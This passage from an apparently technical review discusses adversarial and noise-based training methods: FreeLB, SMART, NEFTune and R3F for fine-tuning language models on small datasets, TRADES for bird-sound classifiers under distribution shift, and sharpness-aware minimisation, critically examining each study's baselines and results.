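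Peroni and colleagues choose settings that maximise the gap between TabPFN's loss and the lowest loss among several standard methods, including XGBoost and random forests. Choosing the settings with the highest loss would fill the training data with tables that no model can predict. On a table of pure noise, for example, TabPFN and the best rival might both have a loss of 0.69, so the gap is zero and the table gets no priority. If TabPFN has a loss of 0.50 where a rival has 0.30, the gap of 0.20 shows that TabPFN can still improve. The method also spreads training over many settings to avoid overfitting the worst one.

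Peroni and colleagues tested the result on two collections of real tables. They rescaled AUC to run from 0 to 1 within each table, which makes differences look larger than in ordinary AUC. After training on 90,000 more synthetic tables, about 1% of the number used originally, TabPFN's average rose from 0.748 to 0.817 on one collection and from 0.903 to 0.930 on the other. The comparison is with the original TabPFN, so some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than the search for difficult tables.

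## Fine-tuning language models on a thousand examples or fewer

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained language model on a small labelled dataset for one task, such as sorting a bank's customer questions by topic. The model has already learned a good deal about language, but it may have hundreds of millions of weights, so it can easily memorise a thousand sentences. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) noted in *FreeLB* that adversarial training usually lowered the clean accuracy of image classifiers, but that several groups had found it raised that of language models.

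### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A worst-case search over text would have to replace words or letters, and no simple rule guarantees that the label stays correct. A word's meaning depends on its context, so a person would have to check each new sentence. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by perturbing the embeddings, since they want a better model and don't need real sentences to use as attacks.

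One experiment supports the assumption that small changes to embeddings leave the meaning intact. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, fine-tune language models with random noise on the embeddings. They added this noise to 5,200 training texts and found that, at the levels used for training, every token (a word or piece of a word) was still closest to its original entry in the model's vocabulary. The noise had a Euclidean length of up to about 8.7 across a text, while Zhu and colleagues' radii ran from 0.15 to 0.6. This is only indirect evidence that adversarial perturbations preserve meaning, because the models differ and a worst-case search can concentrate the change on a few tokens.

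### FreeLB and SMART

PGD trains the model only on the last point of its search. But each step of the search already involves a pass through the network, which could also yield the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. FreeLB uses these gradients:

1. Start from a random point close to the sentence's embeddings.
2. Compute the loss there, with its gradients for the weights and for the embeddings.
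3. Store the weight gradient and take one PGD step on the embeddings.
4. After two or three rounds, update the weights once, using the average of the stored gradients.

FreeLB trains the model on mild perturbations as well as severe ones. If dropout switches off different units at each step of the search for a perturbation, each step attacks a slightly different network, so FreeLB keeps the same units off throughout the search. On RTE, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-large had a median accuracy of 85.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.1% with FreeLB and changing units, and 88.1% with FreeLB and fixed units. Each method was run five times, with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.7 points between runs, which leaves some doubt about the smaller differences.

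RTE has 2,500 training examples and belongs to GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall GLUE test score from 78.3 to 79.4 and its RTE accuracy from 66.4% to 70.1%. It lowered accuracy on MRPC, a paraphrase detection task with 3,700 examples, from 84.8% to 83.5%.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, instead penalised the largest change in the model's predictions, as virtual adversarial training does, within a maximum-norm radius of 0.00001. They added a second penalty, which keeps the predictions close to those of a running average of the model's earlier weights. Removing one penalty at a time gave these accuracies for BERT-base:

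| Fine-tuning | RTE (2,500 examples) | QNLI (108,000) | MNLI (393,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5% | 91.1% | 84.5% |
| SMART | 71.2% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| SMART without the worst-case penalty | 70.8% | 91.3% | 84.8% |
| SMART without the running-average penalty | 71.2% | 91.6% | 85.4% |

SMART gains 7.7 points on RTE with the worst-case search and 7.3 without it. On MNLI, the largest dataset, it gains 1.1 points with the search and 0.3 without it. If perturbations made up for missing data, one would expect the search to help more on RTE, the smaller dataset.

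Jiang and colleagues also tested SMART on much smaller samples, starting from a BERT model already trained on several related language tasks. They used SciTail, which is built from science questions, and SNLI, both of which test whether one sentence follows from another. SMART raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.3% with 23 SciTail examples, and from 82.1% to 82.7% with 549 SNLI examples. Plain BERT scored only 51.2% and 52.5% with the same samples, so training on the related tasks added about 30 points and SMART added less than one.

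FreeLB and SMART set records on GLUE in 2019, but the models had only 110 to 356 million weights, and those records are now of historical interest. Most GLUE tasks also had far more than a thousand training examples.

### Training only a few of the weights

In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen and colleagues combined adversarial training with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which leaves most of the pretrained weights unchanged, on smaller datasets. Their three main fine-tuning methods were LoRA, BitFit and adapters. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. With the matrix sizes they chose for BERT, this means training 18,432 numbers instead of 589,824 for a 768 by 768 weight matrix. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its outputs. Adapters are small extra modules inserted into every layer.

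Training begins with three ordinary epochs. For the next 10 to 20 epochs, each batch goes through the network twice. The first pass gives the clean loss and its gradient with respect to the embeddings. The algorithm then applies FGSM to the embeddings with a radius of 0.0001, and the second pass computes the loss on the perturbed embeddings. Only this second loss updates the weights. If it is no higher than the clean loss, the algorithm divides the radius by ten and repeats the perturbation, although this was rarely necessary.

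Banking77 contains about 10,000 customer questions in 77 categories. With BERT-base, ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning gave these clean accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Training examples | LoRA | BitFit | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36.3% → 43.3% | 44.3% → 48.2% | 58.7% → 63.7% |
| 1,000 | 66.4% → 72.9% | 67.5% → 70.1% | 78.3% → 80.5% |
| 2,000 | 82.5% → 84.8% | 79.6% → 81.6% | 86.2% → 87.2% |
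| 5,000 | 89.1% → 89.9% | 87.7% → 88.4% | 90.6% → 91.4% |
| 10,000 | 91.6% → 91.8% | 90.7% → 90.7% | 92.8% → 93.3% |

Cohen and colleagues ran the same comparison on three other datasets. Adversarial training had the higher average in 56 of the 60 cases, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The radius matters a great deal. With 1,000 questions and LoRA, the best radius in this search, 0.0001, gave 72.9%. A radius of 0.00001 gave 67.4%, barely above ordinary training, and 0.001 gave 63.0%, below it. At 0.01 the model failed almost completely, with 4.4%. The 72.9% is also the main result for that setting. The benefit may be slightly overstated, because the same experiment was used to choose the radius and measure its effect.

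The location of the perturbation matters too. When Cohen and colleagues perturbed the outputs of BERT's first, fifth or tenth layer instead of the embeddings, accuracy was between 6% and 7%. They suggest that these perturbations produce internal states that no real sentence could. But a perturbation of the same size may be too large at one layer and harmless at another, and they don't report searching for a suitable radius at each layer.

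### Signs of undertraining

The largest gains in *Small Data, Big Noise* come from a different model, DeBERTa-v3, on a small subset of Banking77. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 23.6 points with LoRA, 16.0 with BitFit and 13.3 with adapters. When all the weights were trainable, it added only 1.3 points. Cohen and colleagues suggest that restricting the trainable weights focuses the adversarial signal, while full fine-tuning overfits the perturbed examples.

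This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial training works by reducing overfitting. Full fine-tuning leaves the most weights free to overfit, so it should benefit most from a regulariser, whereas LoRA and BitFit already restrict the fit. A simpler possibility is that the ordinary LoRA, BitFit and adapter models hadn't finished learning. Cohen and colleagues report neither the size of the subset nor the baseline accuracies, so this can't be checked directly.

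The models may have been undertrained. The number of epochs does not depend on dataset size, so smaller datasets also mean fewer weight updates. With batches of 32, training on 500 questions takes roughly 200 to 370 updates, compared with 4,000 to 7,200 on all 10,000. The larger benefit on smaller datasets could therefore be due to shorter training rather than to fewer examples. Every method also used a learning rate of 0.0001, with no separate tuning, although LoRA and BitFit often need a higher rate than full fine-tuning. With 500 questions, ordinary LoRA scored 22 points below ordinary adapters on the same data, which suggests that something other than the number of examples limited its score.

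The results also vary between experiments. BERT with LoRA, trained on 1,000 questions with perturbed embeddings, scored 57.6% in the comparison of layers but 72.9% in the main results. The paper does not explain what difference in training caused this 15-point gap, which is more than twice the 6.4 points that adversarial training added.

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, found that ordinary fine-tuning can be a weak baseline. Training RoBERTa-large for longer and correcting a known flaw in the usual optimiser setup raised its median accuracy on MRPC from 84.4% to 89.1%, without any perturbations.

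It is less clear why perturbations would help an undertrained model. Perturbed examples have higher losses and so larger gradients, but AdamW, the optimiser used here, rescales its steps and would cancel much of that effect. Cohen and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training questions, which would help show whether the model was overfitted or undertrained. An overfitted model gets nearly all of those questions right, unlike an undertrained one.

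Stronger baselines gained much less. On BLESS, where the task is to name the relation between two words, DeBERTa-v3 with LoRA and 1,000 examples went from 89.81% to 89.83%. In the BERT experiments, no ordinary model that was already above 85% gained more than about 1.3 points. A gain of up to about a point is probably a more realistic estimate for a well-trained model than 23.6 points. That estimate comes partly from larger samples, since few ordinary models reached 85% with 1,000 examples.

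BLESS also shows a limit of small perturbations to embeddings. Deleting a letter from "card" makes the software split it into "c" and "rd", whose embeddings are far from the original. When every test example had such an error, accuracy was 60.7% with ordinary training and 60.8% with adversarial training. Cohen and colleagues then added a search over real misspellings, using the gradient to predict which one would do the most damage. This raised accuracy on misspelt examples to 65.1% and left clean accuracy at 89.6%.

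### Writing answers after 200 examples

Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned models that write out their answers, using LoRA and 200 examples. SQuAD asks questions about encyclopedia passages, and its score is the share of answers that match the reference exactly. TweetQA asks about tweets and scores the overlap in words:

| Fine-tuning | SQuAD, LLaMA-3.2-1B | SQuAD, Qwen-2.5-7B | TweetQA, LLaMA-2-7B |
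|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9 | 58.0 | 68.1 |
| Random noise (NEFTune) | 59.7 | 58.1 | 69.3 |
| FreeLB | 57.0 | 53.9 | 76.6 |
| SMART | 52.6 | not tested | 66.7 |
| Worst of several rewrites | 59.8 | 72.8 | 80.8 |

FreeLB lost 2 to 4 points on SQuAD and gained more than 8 on TweetQA. SMART lost 6 points on SQuAD and just over one on TweetQA, although it gained one on TweetQA with the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B. Cohen and colleagues do not explain the contrast. With 200 examples, the choice of sample and random seed also matters. Ordinary training of Qwen had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, so its 4-point loss under FreeLB is at most weak evidence of harm.

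The last row shows Cohen and colleagues' own method for written answers. A much larger model, GPT-5.2, rewrites each training example several times with typing errors, paraphrases and changes of style. The algorithm then trains on whichever version has the highest loss. For TweetQA, GPT-5.2 wrote ten new versions of every example in each of 16 epochs, or 32,000 versions of 200 examples. The gains are large, but the extra text may account for much of them. Cohen and colleagues did not try training on a randomly chosen rewrite, which would have separated the effect of the extra text from that of the worst-case choice.

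### Random noise as a substitute

A worst-case search would waste computation if random noise worked as well. In experiments on text, small random changes often have a larger effect than the first-order argument predicts. By that argument, they should do very little because they mostly cancel.

Aghajanyan and colleagues kept the form of SMART's penalty but dropped its search for a worst-case perturbation. Their method, R3F, adds random noise of about 0.00001 to the embeddings and penalises the change in the model's predictions. They wanted to prevent representational collapse, their term for fine-tuning destroying useful features learned in pretraining. With RoBERTa-large, the best of ten R3F runs scored 71.2 on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, compared with published results of 70.6 for SMART and 71.1 for FreeLB. R3F and SMART tied at 91.1% on MNLI, but SMART scored higher on RTE,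 with 92.0% to R3F's 88.5%.

On MRPC, R3F's median accuracy was 91.2%, only about two points higher than with longer ordinary training. Even this gain may not come from the noise. Dropout was on during training, so if the two passes switched off different units, their predictions would have differed even without noise, and R3F would have mostly penalised sensitivity to dropout.

*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) leaves FreeLB and SMART out of its experiments on the grounds that R3F had outperformed both.

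Jain and colleagues found that random noise (NEFTune) worked better than FreeLB when they fine-tuned LLaMA-1-7B on 70,000 instructions. They used ChatGPT to compare the model's answers with those of an older model. The fine-tuned model's win rate was 62.3% after ordinary training, 63.5% after a tuned version of FreeLB and 67.5% after NEFTune. NEFTune also needed no extra passes through the network.

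That measure is a poor stand-in for accuracy. In a similar comparison judged by GPT-4, NEFTune's best-known result, the score of LLaMA-2-7B trained on the Alpaca instructions rose from 29.8% to 64.7%. The average answer also grew from 375 to 1,062 characters, and such judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Length does not explain the whole gain, since prompting an ordinarily trained LLaMA-1 for long and comprehensive answers raised its score from 32.4% to only 48.0%, compared with 62.0% with NEFTune. But scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

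There was some evidence that NEFTune reduced overfitting. The model trained with it had clearly higher loss on the training instructions and slightly lower loss on a different instruction set, and it reproduced less of the exact wording of its training answers. However, these datasets are far larger than a thousand examples, and a model that writes less rigidly does not necessarily classify better.

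On small datasets, Cohen and colleagues found the reverse ranking, with worst-case perturbations of the embeddings ahead of NEFTune. After training on 500 SQuAD examples, DeBERTa-v3 answered 55.0% of questions exactly with either ordinary training or NEFTune, and 57.8% with worst-case perturbations. On BLESS, NEFTune scored 89.1%, slightly below ordinary training.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the benefit to the direction of the worst-case perturbations, but their experiments don't isolate its effect, because they don't state how much random noise they used. NEFTune spreads its noise over all the coordinates of a text. At its lowest usual setting, a question of 12 tokens with 768 coordinates each would get random changes of up to 0.05 per coordinate, about 500 times the worst-case radius of 0.0001. A fair test would compare random and worst-case noise at the same size, and then at the best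 size for each, with equally well-trained models.

### Consistency losses and the cost of searching

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition system trained to judge whether an argument is logically valid, even when its conclusion is absurd. In one part of the task, the system also had to ignore irrelevant statements. The paper compares FreeLB with a consistency loss, which trains the model to make the same prediction when a simple argument is rephrased by rule in more complicated language. Both methods reached 99.47% accuracy, compared with 98.95% for ordinary training.

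The tie is weak evidence about which method is better. The scores are consistent with a test set of about 190 arguments, on which FreeLB and the consistency loss made one error each and ordinary training made two. The FreeLB version also had an extra loss term, and the training set had been expanded by rules from 960 examples to 27,988. But Shaikh and colleagues had a practical reason to prefer the consistency loss, because FreeLB needs more passes through the network for each input.

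Another 2026 comparison, *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues), looks much more favourable to FreeLB. It used FreeLB with LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA-3-8B on four datasets of 7,405 to 33,809 examples. Clean accuracy rose on all four, from 44.0% to 46.8% on one and from 52.6% to 82.1% on another. A gain of nearly 30 points again raises doubts about the baseline, and the paper gives few details of how the baseline was trained.

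Aghajanyan and colleagues estimated the compute per update by counting a backward pass as two forward passes. By this estimate, an ordinary update takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, R3F takes 4, and SMART or FreeLB takes at least 6, rising with the number of search steps. Cohen and colleagues measured a smaller increase for their own one-step search, which raised the time per batch with LoRA from 116 to 163 milliseconds and used almost no extra memory. NEFTune takes practically the same compute as ordinary training.

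With a thousand examples, these differences in training time rarely matter. At the speeds Cohen and colleagues measured, their longest schedule would take about two minutes with adversarial training and a minute and a half without it. The extra time could instead go to 40% more ordinary updates or to trying a few more learning rates, but neither *Small Data, Big Noise* nor the 2026 comparisons tested whether that would close the gap.

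## Bird recordings that differ between training and use

In nearly all the experiments so far, the unperturbed test examples came from the same source as the training examples. This is rarely true for classifiers of bird sounds. Most labelled recordings come from volunteers who point a directional microphone at a singing bird. But biologists monitor bird populations by leaving an omnidirectional microphone in one place for long periods, where it picks up distant birds, several species at once and a lot of background noise. This difference between training and test data is called a distribution shift. Adversarial training raised scores on these field recordings, although perturbing the inputs may account for only part of the gain.

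### Recordings, networks and augmentation

*BirdSet* (Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues, 2024) combines volunteers' recordings from the website Xeno-Canto with expert-labelled field recordings from eight sites. Each site has its own training set, limited to the species found there. In 2025, researchers used BirdSet to compare ordinary and adversarial training. They chose the perturbation radius on one site, Powdermill in the eastern United States, and tested on the other seven. The training sets for those seven contained between 3,626 and 28,403 recordings before the researchers capped each species at 500 and set aside 20% for validation.

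Both networks receive each five-second clip as a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment. One is ConvNeXt, an image classifier with about 88 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet. The other, AudioProtoPNet, adds 20 learned prototypes per species to the same network and classifies a clip by how closely parts of it match the prototypes.

The ordinary training already used heavy augmentation. The team shifted clips in time, changed their volume, masked frequency bands and short stretches of time, and mixed in background noise from field recordings. They also overlaid up to three clips and kept all their labels, because field recordings often contain several species. Any gain from adversarial training is therefore an improvement over training with augmentation designed for this distribution shift.

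The score is mean average precision. For each species, the model ranks all the test clips by its confidence that the species is present. If the species occurs in two clips, ranked first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, which gives an average precision of 0.75. The final score is the mean of these values over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

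### TRADES and two ways to choose the perturbation

The team used a version of TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It minimises

loss on the clean example + (1/λ) × largest difference between the predictions at x and x′

where x′ can be any point in the perturbation set. The two terms are smooth substitutes for the two parts of robust error, clean error and the share of correct examples too close to the boundary, and 1/λ sets the balance between them. As in virtual adversarial training, the penalty's gradient is zero at x′ = x, so Zhang and colleagues start the search from a slightly different, random point.

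The weight of the penalty matters a great deal when there is no shift. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising the weight (1/λ) from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and 81.7%, while robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 44.7% and 50.6%. On MNIST, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

When there are many classes, the penalty can also concentrate on the wrong ones. *THAT* (2021) points out that the usual measure of difference sums contributions from every class, so those with almost no probability can dominate the total. The bird classifiers had to distinguish up to 132 species, but the team used a loss that gives little weight to species that are easily ruled out, which should reduce this problem.

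They gave the two terms equal weight and tested two ways of finding each perturbation with a single FGSM step. The loss-based version looks for the change to the spectrogram that most raises the classification loss, while the embedding-based version looks for the one that most alters the direction of the network's internal feature vectors. Both versions then penalise the resulting change in the predictions. The embedding-based search can therefore use up the allowed perturbation on features that hardly affect the predictions, which would leave little to penalise.

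In both versions, the team also perturbed the network's weights to raise the loss, starting after the eighth of 20 epochs. The comparison with ordinary training therefore measures the combined effect of perturbing inputs and weights.

### Results at seven sites

The table shows mean average precision on unperturbed field recordings after ordinary and adversarial training, averaged over five runs. The recording counts are those of BirdSet, before the cap:

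| Site | Recordings | Species | ConvNeXt, loss-based | ConvNeXt, embedding-based | AudioProtoPNet, loss-based | AudioProtoPNet, embedding-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 16,802 | 132 | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.25 → 0.30 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 16,117 | 89 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.36 → 0.38 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 28,403 | 81 | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.41 | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.41 |
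| Sierra Nevada | 19,390 | 56 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.31 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.30 → 0.32 |
| Europe (NIPS4Bplus) | 24,327 | 51 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Hawaii | 3,626 | 25 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.26 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 5,460 | 21 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.46 → 0.50 | 0.46 → 0.48 |
| Mean | | | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.41 |

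The loss-based version's best mean is 10.5% higher than with ordinary training, and the embedding-based version's is 7.9% higher. When Rauch and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on each site's recordings, the standard deviation between runs was 0.01 to 0.02. Compared with that variation, the gains in the Amazon and at Sapsucker Woods are well beyond chance, but the changes in Hawaii and Europe are not.

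The largest drop in the table is 0.03, for ConvNeXt at High Sierra Nevada with embedding-based perturbations. With loss-based perturbations, the share of clips for which ConvNeXt's most confident answer was correct fell from 61% to 53% at the same site and from 38% to 33% in Hawaii. Averaged over the seven sites, it rose by one percentage point.

Hawaii and High Sierra Nevada have the smallest training sets, so the benefit was not greatest where data were scarcest. More data of the same kind may not help these models much. In BirdSet's own experiments, training ConvNeXt on more than 500,000 recordings instead of each site's training set raised its mean precision across the seven sites only from 0.35 to 0.36.

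### Input perturbation or weight perturbation

The team tried five radii on the Powdermill recordings. They had standardised the spectrograms, so a radius of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 1.3 decibels:

| Training | ConvNeXt, loss-based | ConvNeXt, embedding-based | AudioProtoPNet, loss-based | AudioProtoPNet, embedding-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
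| Radius 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Radius 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Radius 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Radius 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Radius 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Most of the gain already appears at a radius of 0.001, which changes each point of the spectrogram by about a hundredth of a decibel. With embedding-based perturbations, such a small change is very unlikely to be the cause, because even a ten-step embedding-based attack of that size had no measurable effect on the precision of the ordinarily trained networks at Powdermill. The weight perturbation, which was the same at every radius, is a more likely source.

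The loss-based results are less clear, because a ten-step attack of radius 0.001 lowers the ordinary ConvNeXt's precision by about 10%. Increasing the radius from 0.001 to 0.1 added another 0.03 for both networks. This is about a third of the total gain, and the part that most clearly comes from perturbing the inputs. The experiment did not include training with the weight perturbation alone, which would have shown how much of the rest also comes from perturbing the inputs.

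### Why small perturbations might help with new microphones

A different microphone makes some frequencies louder and others quieter, often by much more than 1.3 decibels. Training on small perturbations can still help because it penalises sensitivity in every direction. If a new microphone changes no point in a spectrogram by more than 3 decibels, a linear classifier's score changes by at most 3 times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Adversarial training under the maximum norm penalises that sum.

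Alternatively, small perturbations may remove weak cues. The volunteers' recordings of a species may share faint background sounds, because people tend to find it in similar places. A small perturbation can cancel these cues while leaving a loud song intact, as with the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' problem. Losing the cues reduces accuracy on similar recordings but may not reduce it in the field, where the background is different.

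Both explanations assume that training made the networks much less sensitive to small changes, but the networks were still easy to fool. After loss-based training at radius 0.1, a ten-step attack of half that size still cut precision by more than four-fifths at every test site. One-step FGSM training had also failed against PGD on CIFAR-10. The networks may have become less sensitive to the changes that occur in real recordings while remaining vulnerable to deliberate attacks, but the experiment does not test that directly.

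Loss-based training protected even the embeddings better than embedding-based training did. The team's robustness score is 1 if an attack does no damage and 0.37 if it halves the precision. Under embedding-based attacks of radius 0.05, AudioProtoPNet scored 0.02 after ordinary training, 0.09 after embedding-based training and 0.56 after loss-based training. This suggests that the one-step embedding search found weak perturbations. Its objective has a zero gradient at the original clip, so the step's direction may depend largely on small random changes the team made to the weights during the search.

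### Would the gain survive without the shift?

In a later revision, the team estimated the shift at each site. They used a separate bird-sound model to convert clips into feature vectors, and measured how far the field recordings of each species were from its training recordings. The Amazon had the largest shift, and Hawaii and High Sierra Nevada had the smallest. The rank correlation between shift and gain, which would be 1 if the sites had the same order on both measures, was 0.75 for embedding-based training and 0.43 for loss-based training.

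This is weak evidence, because with seven sites even 0.75 could be due to chance. The number of species fits the gains better, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.79, though it is unclear why the number of species should matter. Powdermill, which the team left out because they had used it to choose the radius, also goes against the pattern. Its estimated shift was among the smaller ones, but its gains were the largest and were already at least 0.06 at the smallest radius.

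On photographs with no shift between training and test data, TRADES usually lowers accuracy. With the two terms of the loss weighted equally, Zhang and colleagues reached 88.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images, against 95.3% for ordinary training. Their radius of 0.031 is about an eighth of the standard deviation of the pixel values, so its relative size is similar to that of the 0.1 used for birds. Adversarial training can still help without a shift, as virtual adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and AdvProp on ImageNet showed.

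The most direct test would be to score the bird classifiers on held-out volunteer recordings as well as field recordings. An equal improvement on both would mean that adversarial training was reducing ordinary overfitting, whereas an improvement only on field recordings would mean that it was helping with the shift. The published scores cover only field recordings. The team also used the loss on held-out volunteer recordings to decide when to stop training, and by then a model may already have overfitted to that kind of recording. Rauch and colleagues saw large networks, including ConvNeXt, overfit early when they measured the loss on field recordings instead. A regulariser could therefore improve field scores just by limiting the damage from stopping too late.

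### Backgrounds that stop predicting the class

Adversarial training can also make a distribution shift more harmful. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that it increases reliance on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In the Waterbirds pictures, for example, most water birds appear against water, so a network can do well in training by recognising the background. When perturbations were limited by the Euclidean norm or the sum of absolute changes, reliance increased whatever the scale of the spurious feature. Under the maximum norm, it increased only when the spurious feature had a larger scale than the real one.

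Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found cases where maximum-norm perturbations help instead. They trained a linear classifier, used it to perturb the data once, and trained a second classifier on the result. The outcome depends on how often the spurious feature agrees with the label and how clearly each feature separates the classes.

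A simple rule that weights each feature by its average product with the label shows why. In this example, the perturbation lowers every average by 0.3. Before that reduction, the core feature's average equals its strength, because it always agrees with the label. A spurious feature of strength 2 that agrees with the label 70% of the time has an average of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, also before the reduction.

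| Core strength | Spurious strength | Agreement with label | Spurious weight ÷ core weight, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 1.80 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Both features lose the same amount, so the one with the smaller average loses a larger share of its weight. Perturbations therefore reduce reliance on a spurious feature if it is only moderately reliable in training or if the core feature is easier to learn, but increase that reliance if the spurious feature is both reliable and easy to learn. Wang and colleagues confirmed this pattern on synthetic data, including when they recomputed the perturbations at every training step. If the same applies to bird recordings, faint background sounds should lose influence, but a loud, consistent background could gain it.

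### Video frames and corrupted photographs

The evidence from photographs is mixed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested whether models do better on shifted data than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Adversarially trained models beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two datasets of video frames. But their ordinary accuracy is usually lower, which lowers the prediction, so a model can beat it by several points and still make more mistakes on the shifted data than an ordinary model.

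Models trained with milder perturbations seem to do better on shifted data than models trained with the strongest ones. *Generalist++* (2025) compared adversarial training methods on CIFAR images corrupted by blur, brightness changes and other distortions. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a larger network scored 74.8% with standard adversarial training and 77.3% with a variant that uses less damaging perturbations. On sequences of gradually altered CIFAR-100 images, the variant raised accuracy from 54.3% to 61.5%. These comparisons do not include ordinary training, so they show only that the choice of perturbation matters.

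*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, presents adversarial training as a general way to improve performance on shifted data because it makes decision boundaries smoother. The bird results support this for some sites, but a smoother boundary doesn't help if it separates recordings by their background instead of by the bird.

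## Perturbing the weights instead of the inputs

In the bird experiments, perturbing the networks' weights may have helped more than perturbing the recordings. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs only the weights. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it to improve accuracy on ordinary data rather than to resist attacks. The objective has the same min-max form as before:

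min over w of [ max over v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) ]

Here w stands for the weights, v for their perturbation and L for the average training loss. The norm is Euclidean, and Foret and colleagues also add ordinary weight decay.

### One step of training

SAM approximates the inner maximisation with a single uphill step:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch with respect to the weights.
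2. Move the weights uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient on the same batch at this new point.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

Each update therefore needs two gradient calculations instead of one. Foret and colleagues tried radii from 0.01 to 0.5 and recommend 0.05 as a default.

Step 4 oddly applies a gradient computed at one point to weights at another. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, explain why this works. Suppose two weights, a and b, have loss ½a² + 5b², so the loss curves ten times as sharply along b. At a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gradient is (1, 1). Moving uphill by 0.1 along each axis leads to (1.1, 0.2), where the gradient is (1.1, 2). The highest loss within the same distance of the starting point lies in the direction (1, 2.15). The gradient at (1.1, 0.2) is much closer to that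 direction than the gradient at the starting point, so stepping against it moves the weights more directly away from the worst nearby point.

The second gradient is still only a rough guide, and extra uphill steps do not improve it. In Chen and Zhou's experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 80.93% with one uphill step, 80.91% with two and 80.65% with four. After several turns in the uphill path, the last gradient may be a poor indication of the direction from the original weights to the worst point. PGD avoids this problem because it changes the inputs and computes the weight gradient at the current weights.

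### Two minima

Near a minimum with curvature c, moving a distance ρ raises the loss by ½cρ². Suppose that one minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. The worst losses nearby are:

| Radius ρ | Sharp minimum, 50ρ² | Flat minimum, 0.1 + 0.5ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 0.045 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.101 |
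| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.105 |

The worst-case objective is lower at the flat minimum than at the sharp one only when the radius ρ exceeds about 0.045. The flat minimum has a training loss of 0.1 instead of 0, so a larger radius gives a flatter solution but a worse fit to the training data. If the flat minimum had a loss of 0.5, ρ would have to exceed 0.1.

The usual argument for flatness is that the test loss resembles the training loss with its minimum slightly displaced. The flat minimum has the lower test loss if the displacement is 0.05, as that row of the table shows, but the sharp minimum does if it is 0.02. Larger samples should displace the minimum less, so on this argument the best radius should shrink as the dataset grows.

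SAM also behaves differently in the two minima. With a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary gradient descent reaches the bottom of the sharp minimum in a single step. SAM with a radius of 0.05 overshoots and then jumps between the points 0.05 to either side of the bottom, where the loss is 0.125. In the flat minimum, it settles within 0.0003 of the bottom. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, cite earlier researchers who found such oscillations along sharply curved directions and proposed that they are the reason SAM ends up in flat regions.

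### Why useful weights need not shrink

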